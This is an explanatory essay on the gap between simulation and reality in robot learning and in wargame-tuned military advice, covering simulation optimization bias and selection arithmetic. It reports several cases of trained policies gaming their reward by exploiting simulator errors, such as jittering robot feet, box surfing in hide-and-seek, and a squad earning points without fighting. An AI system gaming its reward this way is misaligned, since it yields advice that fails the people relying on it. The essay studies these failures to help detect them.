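# The simulation-to-reality gap in robotics as a model for strategic advice tuned on wargames

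## Simulators, wargames and advice tuned on them

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one it represents. Roboticists use the term because they often train a robot's control software in simulation before loading it onto the machine. Some of this software scores well in simulation but fails on hardware, sometimes because its score depended on errors in the simulation. Military staffs also use a simulated environment, the wargame, in which sides compete in a modelled conflict. Researchers now train software in wargames to choose military moves, and they use combat simulations to compare machine-written plans. Advice developed this way could likewise score well because of errors in the simulation and then fail in a real conflict. Robotics is the easier place to begin because experimenters can run the same software in simulation and on hardware and compare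 the results.

### Training robots in simulation

A robot that learns by practice needs a lot of it, and practice on hardware takes up people's time and can't run faster than real time. A half-trained robot can also damage itself or hurt someone. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos et al., 2021) therefore describes simulation as a faster, cheaper and safer source of data. The advantage has grown with computing power. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and credits simulation with a key part in training drones that outraced human champions.

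The robot learns a policy, the rule by which it picks its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, whose internal numbers change during training. Suppose a small wheeled robot has to push a box onto a mark on the floor. Ten times a second, the policy takes the distance from box to mark as input and sets the force of the motors. The robot collects one point of reward for every tenth of a second that the box rests on the mark. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The simulated robot makes thousands of attempts, most of them poor at first, and the training algorithm keeps shifting the policy towards actions that brought in more reward. The sum of the rewards over one attempt is the return. If an attempt lasts ten seconds, and the box reaches the mark after four and stays there, the return is 60.

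No simulator contains everything that acts on a real robot. Most assume that limbs are rigid and motors respond instantly, but real limbs bend, gears have play, and motors weaken when the battery voltage drops. Contact between surfaces is especially hard to compute, so simulators approximate it with single points and simple springs. They seldom include wear, heat or lost messages. A person sharing the robot's space is typically simulated as an agent with a few preset movements, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit the wrong assumptions built into that agent.

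Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. A parameter error is a wrong value in a model whose form is right. If the box-pushing robot's simulator sets the friction between box and floor too low, somebody can measure the floor and correct the value. A structural error is a missing or wrong mechanism, which no choice of values can fix. Suppose the simulated box can slide but cannot tip over. A policy that pushes it near the top edge will do well in simulation but knock the box over in the laboratory, and no friction value will make the simulated box tip. Aljalbout and colleagues give a real example, in which a simulator treats flexible bodies as rigid and adjusting its parameters to match measurements may not help.

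### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues keep the reality gap apart from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. They define it as

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r, \pi) = \left| J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) \right|$$

Here π is the policy, and M_s and M_r are the simulated and the real environment. J is the expected return, the average that the policy would collect over many attempts. (Researchers usually count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones; the box example ignores this.)

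Now suppose the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one. One policy has learned to push with exactly the force that the simulated floor requires, and it earns 60 in simulation. On the real floor the box sticks and arrives late, so the policy earns 30, a performance gap of 30. A second policy pushes harder whenever the box stops moving. It wastes a little time in simulation and earns 58 there, but it earns 55 on the real floor, a gap of 3, even though the error in the friction value is the same. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that an exact replica of the real world is impossible to build but also unnecessary, because a policy can transfer if it is robust to the differences.

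In the invented example, anyone who chose between the two policies by simulated score would take the first, which performs much worse on a real floor. Its score came partly from an error in the simulator, and a search for high scores tends to find such errors, an effect that roboticists call simulation optimization bias. Simulator exploitation is when a policy gains its score through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. It can happen even in a simulator that is accurate on the whole. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the dynamic part of the reality gap as an average over the situations and actions of the real environment, and that average can be small even when the simulator is badly wrong in some rare cases. Training for reward will push a policy towards those cases if they yield a higher reward.

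The performance gap alone also doesn't measure success. A robot that never touches the box scores zero in both simulation and reality, so its gap is zero. Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective of transfer as minimizing the gap, which makes sense only if the policy must also do the task. And since the formula takes the absolute difference, a policy that does better in reality than in simulation has a gap too. For anyone about to rely on a simulation score, the worrying case is a policy that does worse in reality.

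### Wargames and adjudication

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. Wargaming now has many definitions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) prefers to define it as a model of warfare in which the players' decisions affect the course of events and events in turn affect their decisions. Both a two-person board game and a computer-assisted exercise with hundreds of participants can meet this definition.

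Between 1942 and 1945 a Royal Navy unit used wargames to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys. Players playing escort commanders watched the game through a screen that restricted their view, and they could not see the submarines' tracks. The games suggested, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the supply ships. The navy had supposed that they fired from outside the convoy. So a wargame can, under some conditions, teach its players something true about a real opponent.

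A wargame's results depend heavily on adjudication, the process of deciding what each move brings about. If a player sends a battalion against a bridge, rigid adjudication uses fixed rules and data, often with dice, to determine whether the bridge falls. In free adjudication, an umpire decides by professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire can change the result that the rules give, and in consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on an outcome together. A computer can also do all of the adjudication. Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale* that the early Prussian games used tables and dice, and that by the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow.

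Adjudication determines the outcomes of actions in a wargame, as a physics engine does in a robot simulation. A physics engine applies the same equations on every run, but an umpire may rule differently on the same action. To test the consistency of AI umpires, Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games, held the die rolls fixed, and had two AI models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, set how high a roll each action needed. When a model ruled a second time on the same actions, 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes changed if it was adjusting a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent if it set the number alone. The experiment measured only consistency, and a consistent umpire could still be wrong every time. A consistent bias is easier to exploit than inconsistency, because a player or a training algorithm can learn to count on it.

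The UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook warns that a game can teach false lessons if it overstates or understates the effect of some factor. It also cautions that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible without showing that it is probable.

### Trained advice and selected advice

Exercise-tuned advice is strategic advice that has been trained in wargames or selected because it did well in them. Neither method is practical on a large scale with human players, because they are expensive. *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), from the wargaming site Turn Zero, reports that games with human players are usually run once or twice, while AI now makes thousands of runs possible. Chretien (2026), a retired US Army officer, turned his own board game about military supply into a program with AI help and ran it 1,000 times, as described in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment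 Wargame 1,000 Times?* Whether a game without people is still a wargame depends partly on the definition. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) argues that for some applications an adaptive AI can make the players' decisions and keep to the spirit of the exercise.

The policy is trained like the box-pushing robot. It plays a computerized wargame repeatedly, with the game's victory points as reward. In *AI and Wargaming*, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) examined the prospects for AI in wargaming for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which hoped, among other things, that AI would discover better tactics for existing forces. They saw a problem with the points, because a designer has to decide how many a lost company is worth against a captured town, and a poor balance can produce implausible play. They also found that policies trained by reinforcement learning often fit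 the training scenario too closely, so that even a small change to the game can sharply reduce their performance.

Selection needs no learning at all. A staff, or a program, draws up several courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), plays each one through, and keeps whichever did best. Human planners have done this for a long time, and the UK handbook calls the course-of-action wargame probably the most common form in British defence. Software makes the pool larger and the choice mechanical. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, write the choice as a formula in a small synthetic benchmark. Their program picks the plan b with the highest value of

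$$S(b) = 0.45\,Q + 0.25\,D + 0.10\,V - 0.20\,P$$

where Q is a quality score that weighs effectiveness against cost and risk, D stands for agreement with military doctrine, V for the variety of the candidate plans, and P for the pressure from the strongest enemy reply. All four come from the benchmark's own rules of thumb.

In another test, they kept Blue's plans fixed across 50 invented scenarios and varied only the enemy. Blue won 92 per cent of the time when Red answered with a single random plan, and 82 per cent when Red drew eight plans and used the one with the highest quality score. A simplified attrition formula decided who won, so the percentages are not evidence about real battles. But because only Red's planning changed, ten points of Blue's 92 per cent came from facing a weaker opponent.

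*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed combat simulator, with weapon ranges, random hits and a reacting opponent, to score plans written by language models. Mission success was 19.4 per cent higher than with plans that a language model wrote in a single step. The same simulator scored both sets of plans, so the gain is in simulated performance. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) compares both routes, testing a language model's plans against reinforcement-learning algorithms and a human expert in a militarized version of StarCraft II.

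A plan can be selected because of the game's errors even if its author has never seen the game. Among many plans of roughly equal merit, those the game overrates are the most likely to win, just as the first box-pushing policy beat the second. Selection can only choose among existing plans, though, while training can build an exploit step by step over thousands of games. The distinction is less clear when a program revises its best plans in response to the game's feedback and enters them again, as the one built by Vidra and colleagues does.

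Planners rely on such scores because they have nothing better. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of AI agents check an outcome that anyone can verify, such as a repaired piece of software. Operational planning has no such outcome, so they grade its first stage against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The performance-gap formula needs both a simulated return and a real one, and a wargame supplies only the simulated one. Researchers can measure the box-pushing robot's real return in an afternoon in the laboratory, but measuring a war plan's real return would take a war, which allows only one attempt and so gives no average.

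### Correspondences and remedies

The parts of a robot simulator have rough counterparts in a wargame.

| Robot simulator | Wargame | Example of an error in the wargame |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Adjudication rules or umpire | Vehicles never run out of fuel |
| Friction values | Hit probabilities | A missile hits twice as often as the real one |
| Sensors | Intelligence reports | The commander instantly sees what every unit sees |
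| Simulated people | Opposing players | The enemy repeats one scripted defence |

A wrong hit probability is a parameter error, which trials on a firing range could correct. The other examples are structural errors. The one about intelligence occurs in existing products. In the commercial computer wargames that Goodman and colleagues examined, the player immediately sees whatever any friendly unit sees. A real commander has to wait for reports, and a unit under fire may send only a rough estimate of what it faces. Scripted enemies are also common, and Huang and colleagues complain that they can reduce the testing of a plan to one-sided target practice.

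Roboticists use three kinds of remedy for the reality gap. Domain randomization trains a policy across many versions of a simulator with randomly varied settings, so that the policy cannot depend on any one version. System identification sets the simulator's parameters to reproduce measurements of the real system. Real-world fine-tuning takes a policy trained in simulation and trains it further on data from the real system.

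## Simulated robots that scored by exploiting errors in the physics

The Open Ant is a four-legged robot that weighs 1.2 kilograms and has two motors in each leg. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, designed it for researchers who usually work only in simulation. It comes with its own simulator, so they can run the same policy on both. The robot has to walk back and forth across a small arena, and its reward at time step t is

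$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1})^{\top}\mathbf{u}_t$$

where p is the robot's position and u is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction it should go. In words, the reward is the distance gained in the right direction since the last step. How the robot gains it makes no difference.

In early experiments, policies trained in the simulator earned high rewards by rapidly switching the motors between extreme commands, a pattern known as bang-bang control. The simulated robot's feet jittered, and the robot slid forward. The same movements did not carry the real robot forward.

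### Why jittering paid

The error lay in the simulated contact between the feet and the floor. The simulator runs on MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. In a hard-contact model, the floor pushes on a foot only while the foot is not moving away from it. MuJoCo drops this condition because, according to *Computation*, a chapter of its manual, the condition is very hard to compute once there is friction, and real materials give a little anyway. So a simulated foot sinks slightly into the floor, and the floor may still push on it as it rises. Friction may also take less energy out of a sliding foot than it should, and a foot can start to slip only if it also moves slightly up or down. *Computation* calls these effects "numerically small yet undesirable" but argues that they matter little in practice, because robot designers usually make the parts that touch the ground soft.

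A robot that takes two steps a second would gain little from a small physics error at each contact, but if its feet shake many times a second, the error can add up. Lupu and colleagues do not trace the mechanism in detail. One plausible explanation is that the simulated feet grip harder on the backward half of each shake than on the forward half, because the force from the floor changes as they bounce. The body would then creep forward a little with each shake. The simulated motors probably contributed by reacting too strongly to small errors in joint position. Lupu and colleagues compensated by adding a lag to the motor model, with a time constant of 0.12 seconds.

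The researchers stopped the exploit by changing two MuJoCo settings that control the softness and damping of contacts. They then sent rapid commands to the simulated motors to check whether the robot still slid. They had measured some of the other settings on the real robot, finding the friction by standing it on a tilted plate of floor material and the joint stiffness by pressing one leg onto a kitchen scale. They report no such measurement for the softness of the contacts, only that the new values stopped the sliding, so other exploits may remain. The check depended on knowing that a real robot would stay in place, which was easy to find out because they had one.

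A simulator can also mislead without such a glaring exploit. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of walking. They picked ten with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres a second, and let each control the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, so the simulator had the main physics right. But the fastest policy in simulation came only sixth on the real robot, so anyone choosing by simulated speed would have passed over five better policies. There were only ten runs, though, and in some the robot got caught in its own cable.

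### Earlier cases

Researchers have known about such exploits since at least 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His program scored each creature on a task such as swimming, kept the best ones and bred altered copies from them. This method differs from reinforcement learning, but it also pushes behaviour towards high scores. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, still links to a video of outtakes that show creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

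Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain two of these exploits. Sims's first simulator calculated motion by the Euler method, which moves time forward in short steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. The resulting errors are small for slow motion but grow quickly for fast motion. Take a weight that bounces on a spring without friction. Its energy should stay the same, but the Euler method multiplies it at every step by

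$$1 + (\omega h)^2$$

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once every two seconds gains about 1 per cent of energy per simulated second, which is easy to overlook. At ten bounces a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. His jumping creatures profited from a bug in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

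Another of Sims's problems looked similar but was caused by the reward, not the physics. He scored walkers by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. The physics was correct, and a real tower would fall over too, but the reward counted falling as walking. Improving the simulator would not have fixed this. A wargame can have the same fault if its victory points are badly balanced.

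The case most similar to the Open Ant's jitter comes from a project that evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their time steps were so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a corrective force, which the robots used to vibrate across the ground without using energy of their own. The researchers patched the simulator by raising the damping, setting a minimum robot size and changing how it calculated the time step.

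In a 1997 experiment that Lehman and colleagues also describe, Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher, was evolving control software for the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces that would have been deadly in a real landing but were too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

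Programs can exploit flaws in their opponents as well as errors in simulated physics. In a class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One evolved program had learned very little about five-in-a-row but won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. The other programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include the piece, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

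Fixing one fault in a simulation does not always prevent further exploits. When a team used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the first results put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 stories from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often exploits happen. Exploits did occur in very different kinds of software, usually through a fault the programmers didn't know about.

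### Hide-and-seek and a rule about movement

The best-known recent case is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents against each other, also in MuJoCo. At each time step, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

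After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in over ramps, and by about 110 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena beforehand. By 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp locking to be the last stage.

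The exploit was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the movement rule did not check whether they were standing on the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold on to the box and move it too. A person standing on a real crate cannot drag it along by pulling at it. This is a structural error, like the simulated box that could not tip over. A comparable gap in a combat simulator let a simulated army commander drive armour over impassable ground.

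The seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to learn box-surfing, so an inspection after 200 million would have found nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, the rooms and the number of boxes from game to game, but this did not help because the movement rule stayed the same. The hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building, which did not expose the error and guarded against a tactic that could exist only in this simulator. In a wargame where both sides train on the same rules, a false tactic could likewise produce a false defence, and the exchange might look like a sensible contest between two competent players.

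The exploit did no harm because Baker and colleagues were studying how competition produces new skills and had no plan to put the policies on robots. In their review of robot learning in randomized simulations, Muratore and colleagues cite the exploit as an example of behaviour that would be highly undesirable if the policy had to work on real hardware.

### Simulation optimization bias

Each exploit so far had an identifiable fault behind it. But the winning score can be too high even if the simulator is wrong equally often in both directions. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a formula. They treat the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction values, as uncertain, and draw them at random from a range of plausible values. Each draw ξ gives a slightly different simulator. J(θ, ξ)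 is the expected return of policy θ in simulator ξ. Training on n simulators means looking for the policy with the highest average

$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

The simulation optimization bias is then

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \;\geq\; 0$$

The first term is the winning score in training, averaged over many repetitions of training, each with fresh simulators. The second is the best average score that any single policy could achieve across all possible simulators.

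To see why b cannot be negative, let θ* be the policy with the highest true score. In any one repetition, the winner on the n training simulators scores at least as high on them as θ* does, because otherwise θ* would have won. The score of θ* on those simulators equals its true score on average, since nobody chose it by looking at them. So the average winning score is at least the true score of θ*. Because the winner's own true score can't exceed that of θ*, the winning score overstates the winner's true score by at least b on average.

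Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult, who is on either Mars or Venus and doesn't know which. The person can adjust only the extension of the spring and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The planets differ in gravity, and their catapults have different springs. The probability of Venus is 70 per cent, so about 21 of 30 simulated throws should be on Venus. Suppose that by chance 25 are. With the paper's constants, the best setting for those 30 throws gives an average height of about 19 metres across them. Its true average is about 32 metres, compared with 30 for the best possible setting. Other sets of throws make the result look worse than it is, but the errors do not quite cancel. Averaged over many sets of 30 throws, the estimated height is 0.91 metres too low. The bias shrinks as the number of simulated throws rises.

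### How SPOTA decides when to stop training

Nobody can calculate b directly for a real training problem, because its second term requires finding the best policy across infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), instead estimates a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how much worse a given policy does than the best possible one.

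1. Draw a few simulators at random, five at the start, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw fresh simulators and train a reference policy on those, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
3. Run the candidate and the reference in the simulators on which the reference trained, with the same starting positions and the same random noise for both. Record how far the reference beats the candidate.
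4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, its training probably went badly, so try the other references in that simulator. If none of them beats the candidate, count the difference as zero.
5. Average all the differences. Then resample them 1,000 times to get an upper bound that the true gap should stay below with about 95 per cent confidence.
6. If the bound is below a threshold set in advance, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise go back to the first step with more simulators.

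The references have an advantage because they are tested on simulators they trained on, which the candidate has not seen. If the candidate's score depends on peculiarities of its own training simulators, it will clearly lose to the references. If the score depends on features that all the simulators share, the references can beat the candidate by only a little. The procedure takes a lot of computation, because every round requires 21 training runs and only one of them produces a policy that anyone will use.

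Muratore and colleagues tested the result on two laboratory machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre. The Cart-Pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They set the thresholds at 50 points for the Ball-Balancer and 60 for the Cart-Pole, in attempts of at least 2,000 time steps worth at most one point each. The final policies had bounds of 46 and 55. For comparison, they trained policies on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values. These solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed all but two Ball-Balancer trials and every Cart-Pole trial. The SPOTA policies succeeded in most cases without further training.

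The successful transfer is due mainly to domain randomization, the varying of simulator settings that SPOTA uses. Policies from EPOpt, an earlier randomization method without SPOTA's stopping rule, also transferred in most cases. SPOTA adds an estimate of how much the policy would lose in another simulator from the same range. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate applies to reality only if reality lies within that range, which nobody can guarantee. The Cart-Pole may lie outside it. All policies did worse on it than on the Ball-Balancer, and Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear whose effects their simulators left out. If no simulator includes the wear, neither the candidate nor the references can be trained to handle it, and the estimate cannot account for it.

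### The arithmetic of selection

The same bias appears when a staff selects among finished plans. Suppose that 100 plans are all worth exactly 50 points. The simulator's rating of each has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan will score about 75 even though it is no better than the others. Testing more plans increases the overestimate, and the winner of 1,000 equal plans would score about 82.

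Real plans differ in quality. Suppose that their true values also follow a bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The scores now vary for two reasons, and their standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The winner scores about 50 + 2.5 × 14, or 85. On average, the part of its lead that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors. Here the fraction is one half. The winner is therefore worth about 68, which is 18 points better than a plan picked at random but 17 points less than its score. Selection was worth doing, although half of the apparent gain is false.

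The next table keeps the 100 plans and their true values the same and varies only the quality of the simulator.

| Standard deviation of simulator error | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 78 | 72 |
| 10 | 85 | 68 |
| 20 | 106 | 61 |

The worst simulator gives its winning plan the highest score, even though that plan is the poorest of the winners. If two offices each present the plan that scored highest in their own simulator, and the scores are 106 and 78, the scores alone are no reason to prefer the first plan.

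Someone who knew both standard deviations could correct for this by discounting the winner's lead. But measuring the errors requires comparing simulated results with real ones, which roboticists can do. Muratore and colleagues' review describes a measure by Kadian and colleagues, who ran robot navigation policies in simulation and in reality and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 predicts good transfer, and one near 0 indicates that the policies exploited the simulator. In the example with equal standard deviations, the correlation would be about 0.71, and its square, 0.5, is the fraction of the lead that is real. Strategists cannot calculate this correlation for war plans, which have no set of real scores.

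Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic, because it makes very large errors very rare, and an exploit is a very large error. If one of the 100 plans happens to use a gap in the rules worth 60 extra points, it will probably win even if it is otherwise mediocre. On the other hand, the errors of similar plans are rarely independent. If the game makes air power too effective, every plan that relies on aircraft will score too high, and 100 variations on an air campaign offer far fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky error. The winner's score would then be less inflated relative to the other air plans, but they would all rank too high against ground plans.

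### Why replaying the game removes only some of the error

Many wargames use dice or a computer's random numbers, and a plan may win through luck. The obvious answer is to play it again. If a staff plays one plan m times, its average score is

$$\bar{S} = V + E + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j$$

V is the plan's true value, E is the error that the rules introduce when scoring this plan, and D_j is the luck of the dice in game j. Good and bad luck gradually cancel over many games. E has no index j because the rules are the same each time, so the error doesn't cancel. If the rules never let vehicles run out of fuel, they will favour a long advance as much in the thousandth game as in the first.

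In the earlier example, 100 plans had equal value and the rule error had a standard deviation of 10. If dice add a second error with a standard deviation of 20, the winning plan will score about 106 when the staff plays each plan once, about 76 when it averages 100 games per plan, and about 75 with 1,000. Replaying removes about 31 points of overestimate, which is well worth the computing time. The other 25 points come from the rule error, and even a million games would not remove them.

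Repeating the game can even make the result more misleading, because the statistics look better. After 1,000 games, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends only about 1.2 points either side of a plan's average score. The interval shows how precisely the staff knows the plan's expected score in this game. For the winner in this example, the true value is about 25 points below the average, far outside the interval.

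An AI umpire's errors can be random, like dice rolls, or systematic, like a flaw in the game's rules. The inconsistency that Epstein measured averages out over many games, but a model's steady tendency to overrate surprise attacks, for example, would not. Running more games can reduce that systematic error only if the games use different umpires or rules, and only to the extent that those umpires and rules don't share the same mistake.

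## A simulated army commander that drove armour over impassable ground

At the US Army Research Laboratory, a policy that commanded a simulated brigade learned to send armoured vehicles across ground that real ones cannot cross. This is the closest documented military counterpart to the Open Ant's sliding feet. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) mention it only briefly in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, because they were testing whether reinforcement learning could produce an "artificial commander". This software directs a force in a simulated battle and might later advise officers commanding a real one.

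### TigerClaw in StarCraft II and OpSim

The test battle, TigerClaw, pits a Blue brigade against a Red force across a wadi (a desert riverbed), which vehicles can cross at only a few points. Blue has to cross it, defeat Red and capture certain places. To train a policy on this battle, the researchers needed a fast simulator that could run many copies at once, accept commands from other software, and represent terrain and weapons realistically. They found none that met all their requirements, so they adapted two that met some.

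One was StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. Its siege tanks stood in for armour, its Banshee aircraft for army aviation and its Marines for infantry. The researchers took weapon ranges from public sources and speeds from the scenario's operations order. They had to estimate how much damage each unit could do and survive, aiming for values that would make the battle challenging for both sides. Real battles are often one-sided, so this aim could make the estimates less accurate. Red either followed a script or made an all-out attack under the control of the game's built-in bot.

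The other was OpSim, a planning tool that connects to command software the US Army uses. It normally simulates several plans and ranks them by casualties, fuel, ammunition and other criteria, so it already selects advice by simulated results. The two versions of TigerClaw rewarded the policy differently.

| Event | Points in StarCraft II | Points in OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Blue crosses the wadi | +10 (−10 for retreating back) | none |
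| Red unit destroyed | +10 | +1 (+0.5 if damaged) |
| Blue unit destroyed | −10 | −1 (−0.5 if damaged) |
| Distance from the goal | none | −0.01 per kilometre at every step |

In both versions, trading one Blue unit for one Red unit carries no net penalty. Goecks and colleagues noticed that trained policies will sacrifice units whenever this raises the final reward, which a human commander might refuse to do. They found it hard to choose penalties that prevented this without interfering with the other goals.

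The StarCraft II policy trained on 8,000 battles against the bot. In 100 test battles, it scored slightly higher and lost fewer units than a human player did in ten. In the much larger OpSim run, 39 parallel processes simulated 212,000 battles in 44 hours. TigerClaw takes eight hours in real time, so fighting 212,000 full-length battles one after another would take more than 190 years.

The researchers kept the version of the OpSim policy with the highest average reward and ran it in another 100 battles. They compared it with a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine. Blue's average losses fell from about 4 units under the rule-based commander to 0.4 under the policy, and Red's rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The policy did this by fighting only with its strongest companies, those with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping its vulnerable units out of contact.

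Luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold fall in losses over 100 fresh battles. But the policy was tested in the same simulator it had trained on, so any error in OpSim's rules affected the test as well. The comparison also favoured the policy, which had adapted to OpSim over 212,000 battles, while the rule-based commander followed doctrine meant for real war. The improvement may come partly from good tactics and partly from adaptation to OpSim's errors, and the casualty figures don't show how much each contributed.

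### Armour on the wrong side of the map

In early experiments, a fault in the simulator let armoured units cross terrain that was meant to be impassable, and the policy exploited it. Goecks and colleagues do not say whether this happened in StarCraft II or OpSim, so there is no basis for attributing the OpSim casualty figures to it. They also do not say whether the fault lay in the movement rules or the map.

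Both reward schemes would have encouraged the shortcut. In StarCraft II, crossing the wadi earned points directly. In OpSim, the attacker lost points for every step spent far from the goal, so a straight route lost fewer points than a detour to a crossing point. The shortcut would also have changed the battle. An attacker who must use a few crossings is easy to predict, so a defender can concentrate forces there. A plan that ignores the wadi avoids that defence in simulation, but in a real attack the tanks would have to stop at its edge.

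Goecks and colleagues remark that such exploits often go unnoticed until somebody carefully examines the trained policy's behaviour. The reward curve is little help, since it rises for an exploit just as it does for a good tactic. The researchers found tools for replaying and displaying the battles essential, and wanted better ones. They also saw exploits as useful, because a policy that finds a loophole shows the developers what to repair.

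Watching a replay works well for catching tanks in a riverbed, because anyone with a map can see the mistake. Other errors can't be seen in a replay. Suppose OpSim made the Abrams tank harder to destroy than it really is. A policy that exploited this error would fight with its tanks and hold its weaker units back, as the trained policy did. This is also a sensible way to fight, and there is no evidence that OpSim has this error, but a replay could not rule it out.

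### A squad that scored without fighting

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a more recent US Army prototype for leaders of small units, who often have only a few hours to plan. The leader marks the terrain, the mission and the expected enemy on a tablet map, and a policy trains on a simulation of that situation to propose a course of action. In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Training had to finish within six hours on a single high-end desktop computer.

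Corbett trained five variants, changing one setting at a time. The curiosity bonus in the table is a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Variant | Average reward | Enemy kills per attempt | Own losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter training horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
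| No squad rewards | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three highest-scoring variants never killed an enemy or lost a soldier. The only variant that killed anyone scored 2.04, but that score can't be compared directly with the others because Corbett had removed some of the rewards for kills and losses. A leader who picked the variant with the highest score would get a squad that does not carry out its mission.

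The rewards suggest that the points came from approaching the enemy. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or about 9.5 in total. Each decision that moved the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and each that moved it farther away lost 0.0008. An attempt could last 5,000 steps, so with one decision per step, approaching could earn up to 10 points, slightly more than winning. Corbett lists no other source of points apart from kills. To reach 8.66 by approaching alone, the squad would have to move closer in about 90 per cent of its decisions.

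The squad could have done that by loitering, because the reward counted only the direction of each move. Many short steps forward and an occasional long step back would earn points indefinitely. The Open Ant's reward doesn't have this weakness because it counts distance, so a step back cancels a step forward. But the squad could also have spent the whole attempt walking towards a distant enemy without loitering, since each step covers only a fraction of a metre.

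The training algorithm also counts later rewards for less, which complicates the comparison. Each decision's delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so even an endless series of approach payments is worth at most

$$0.002 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.002}{1 - 0.99} = 0.2$$

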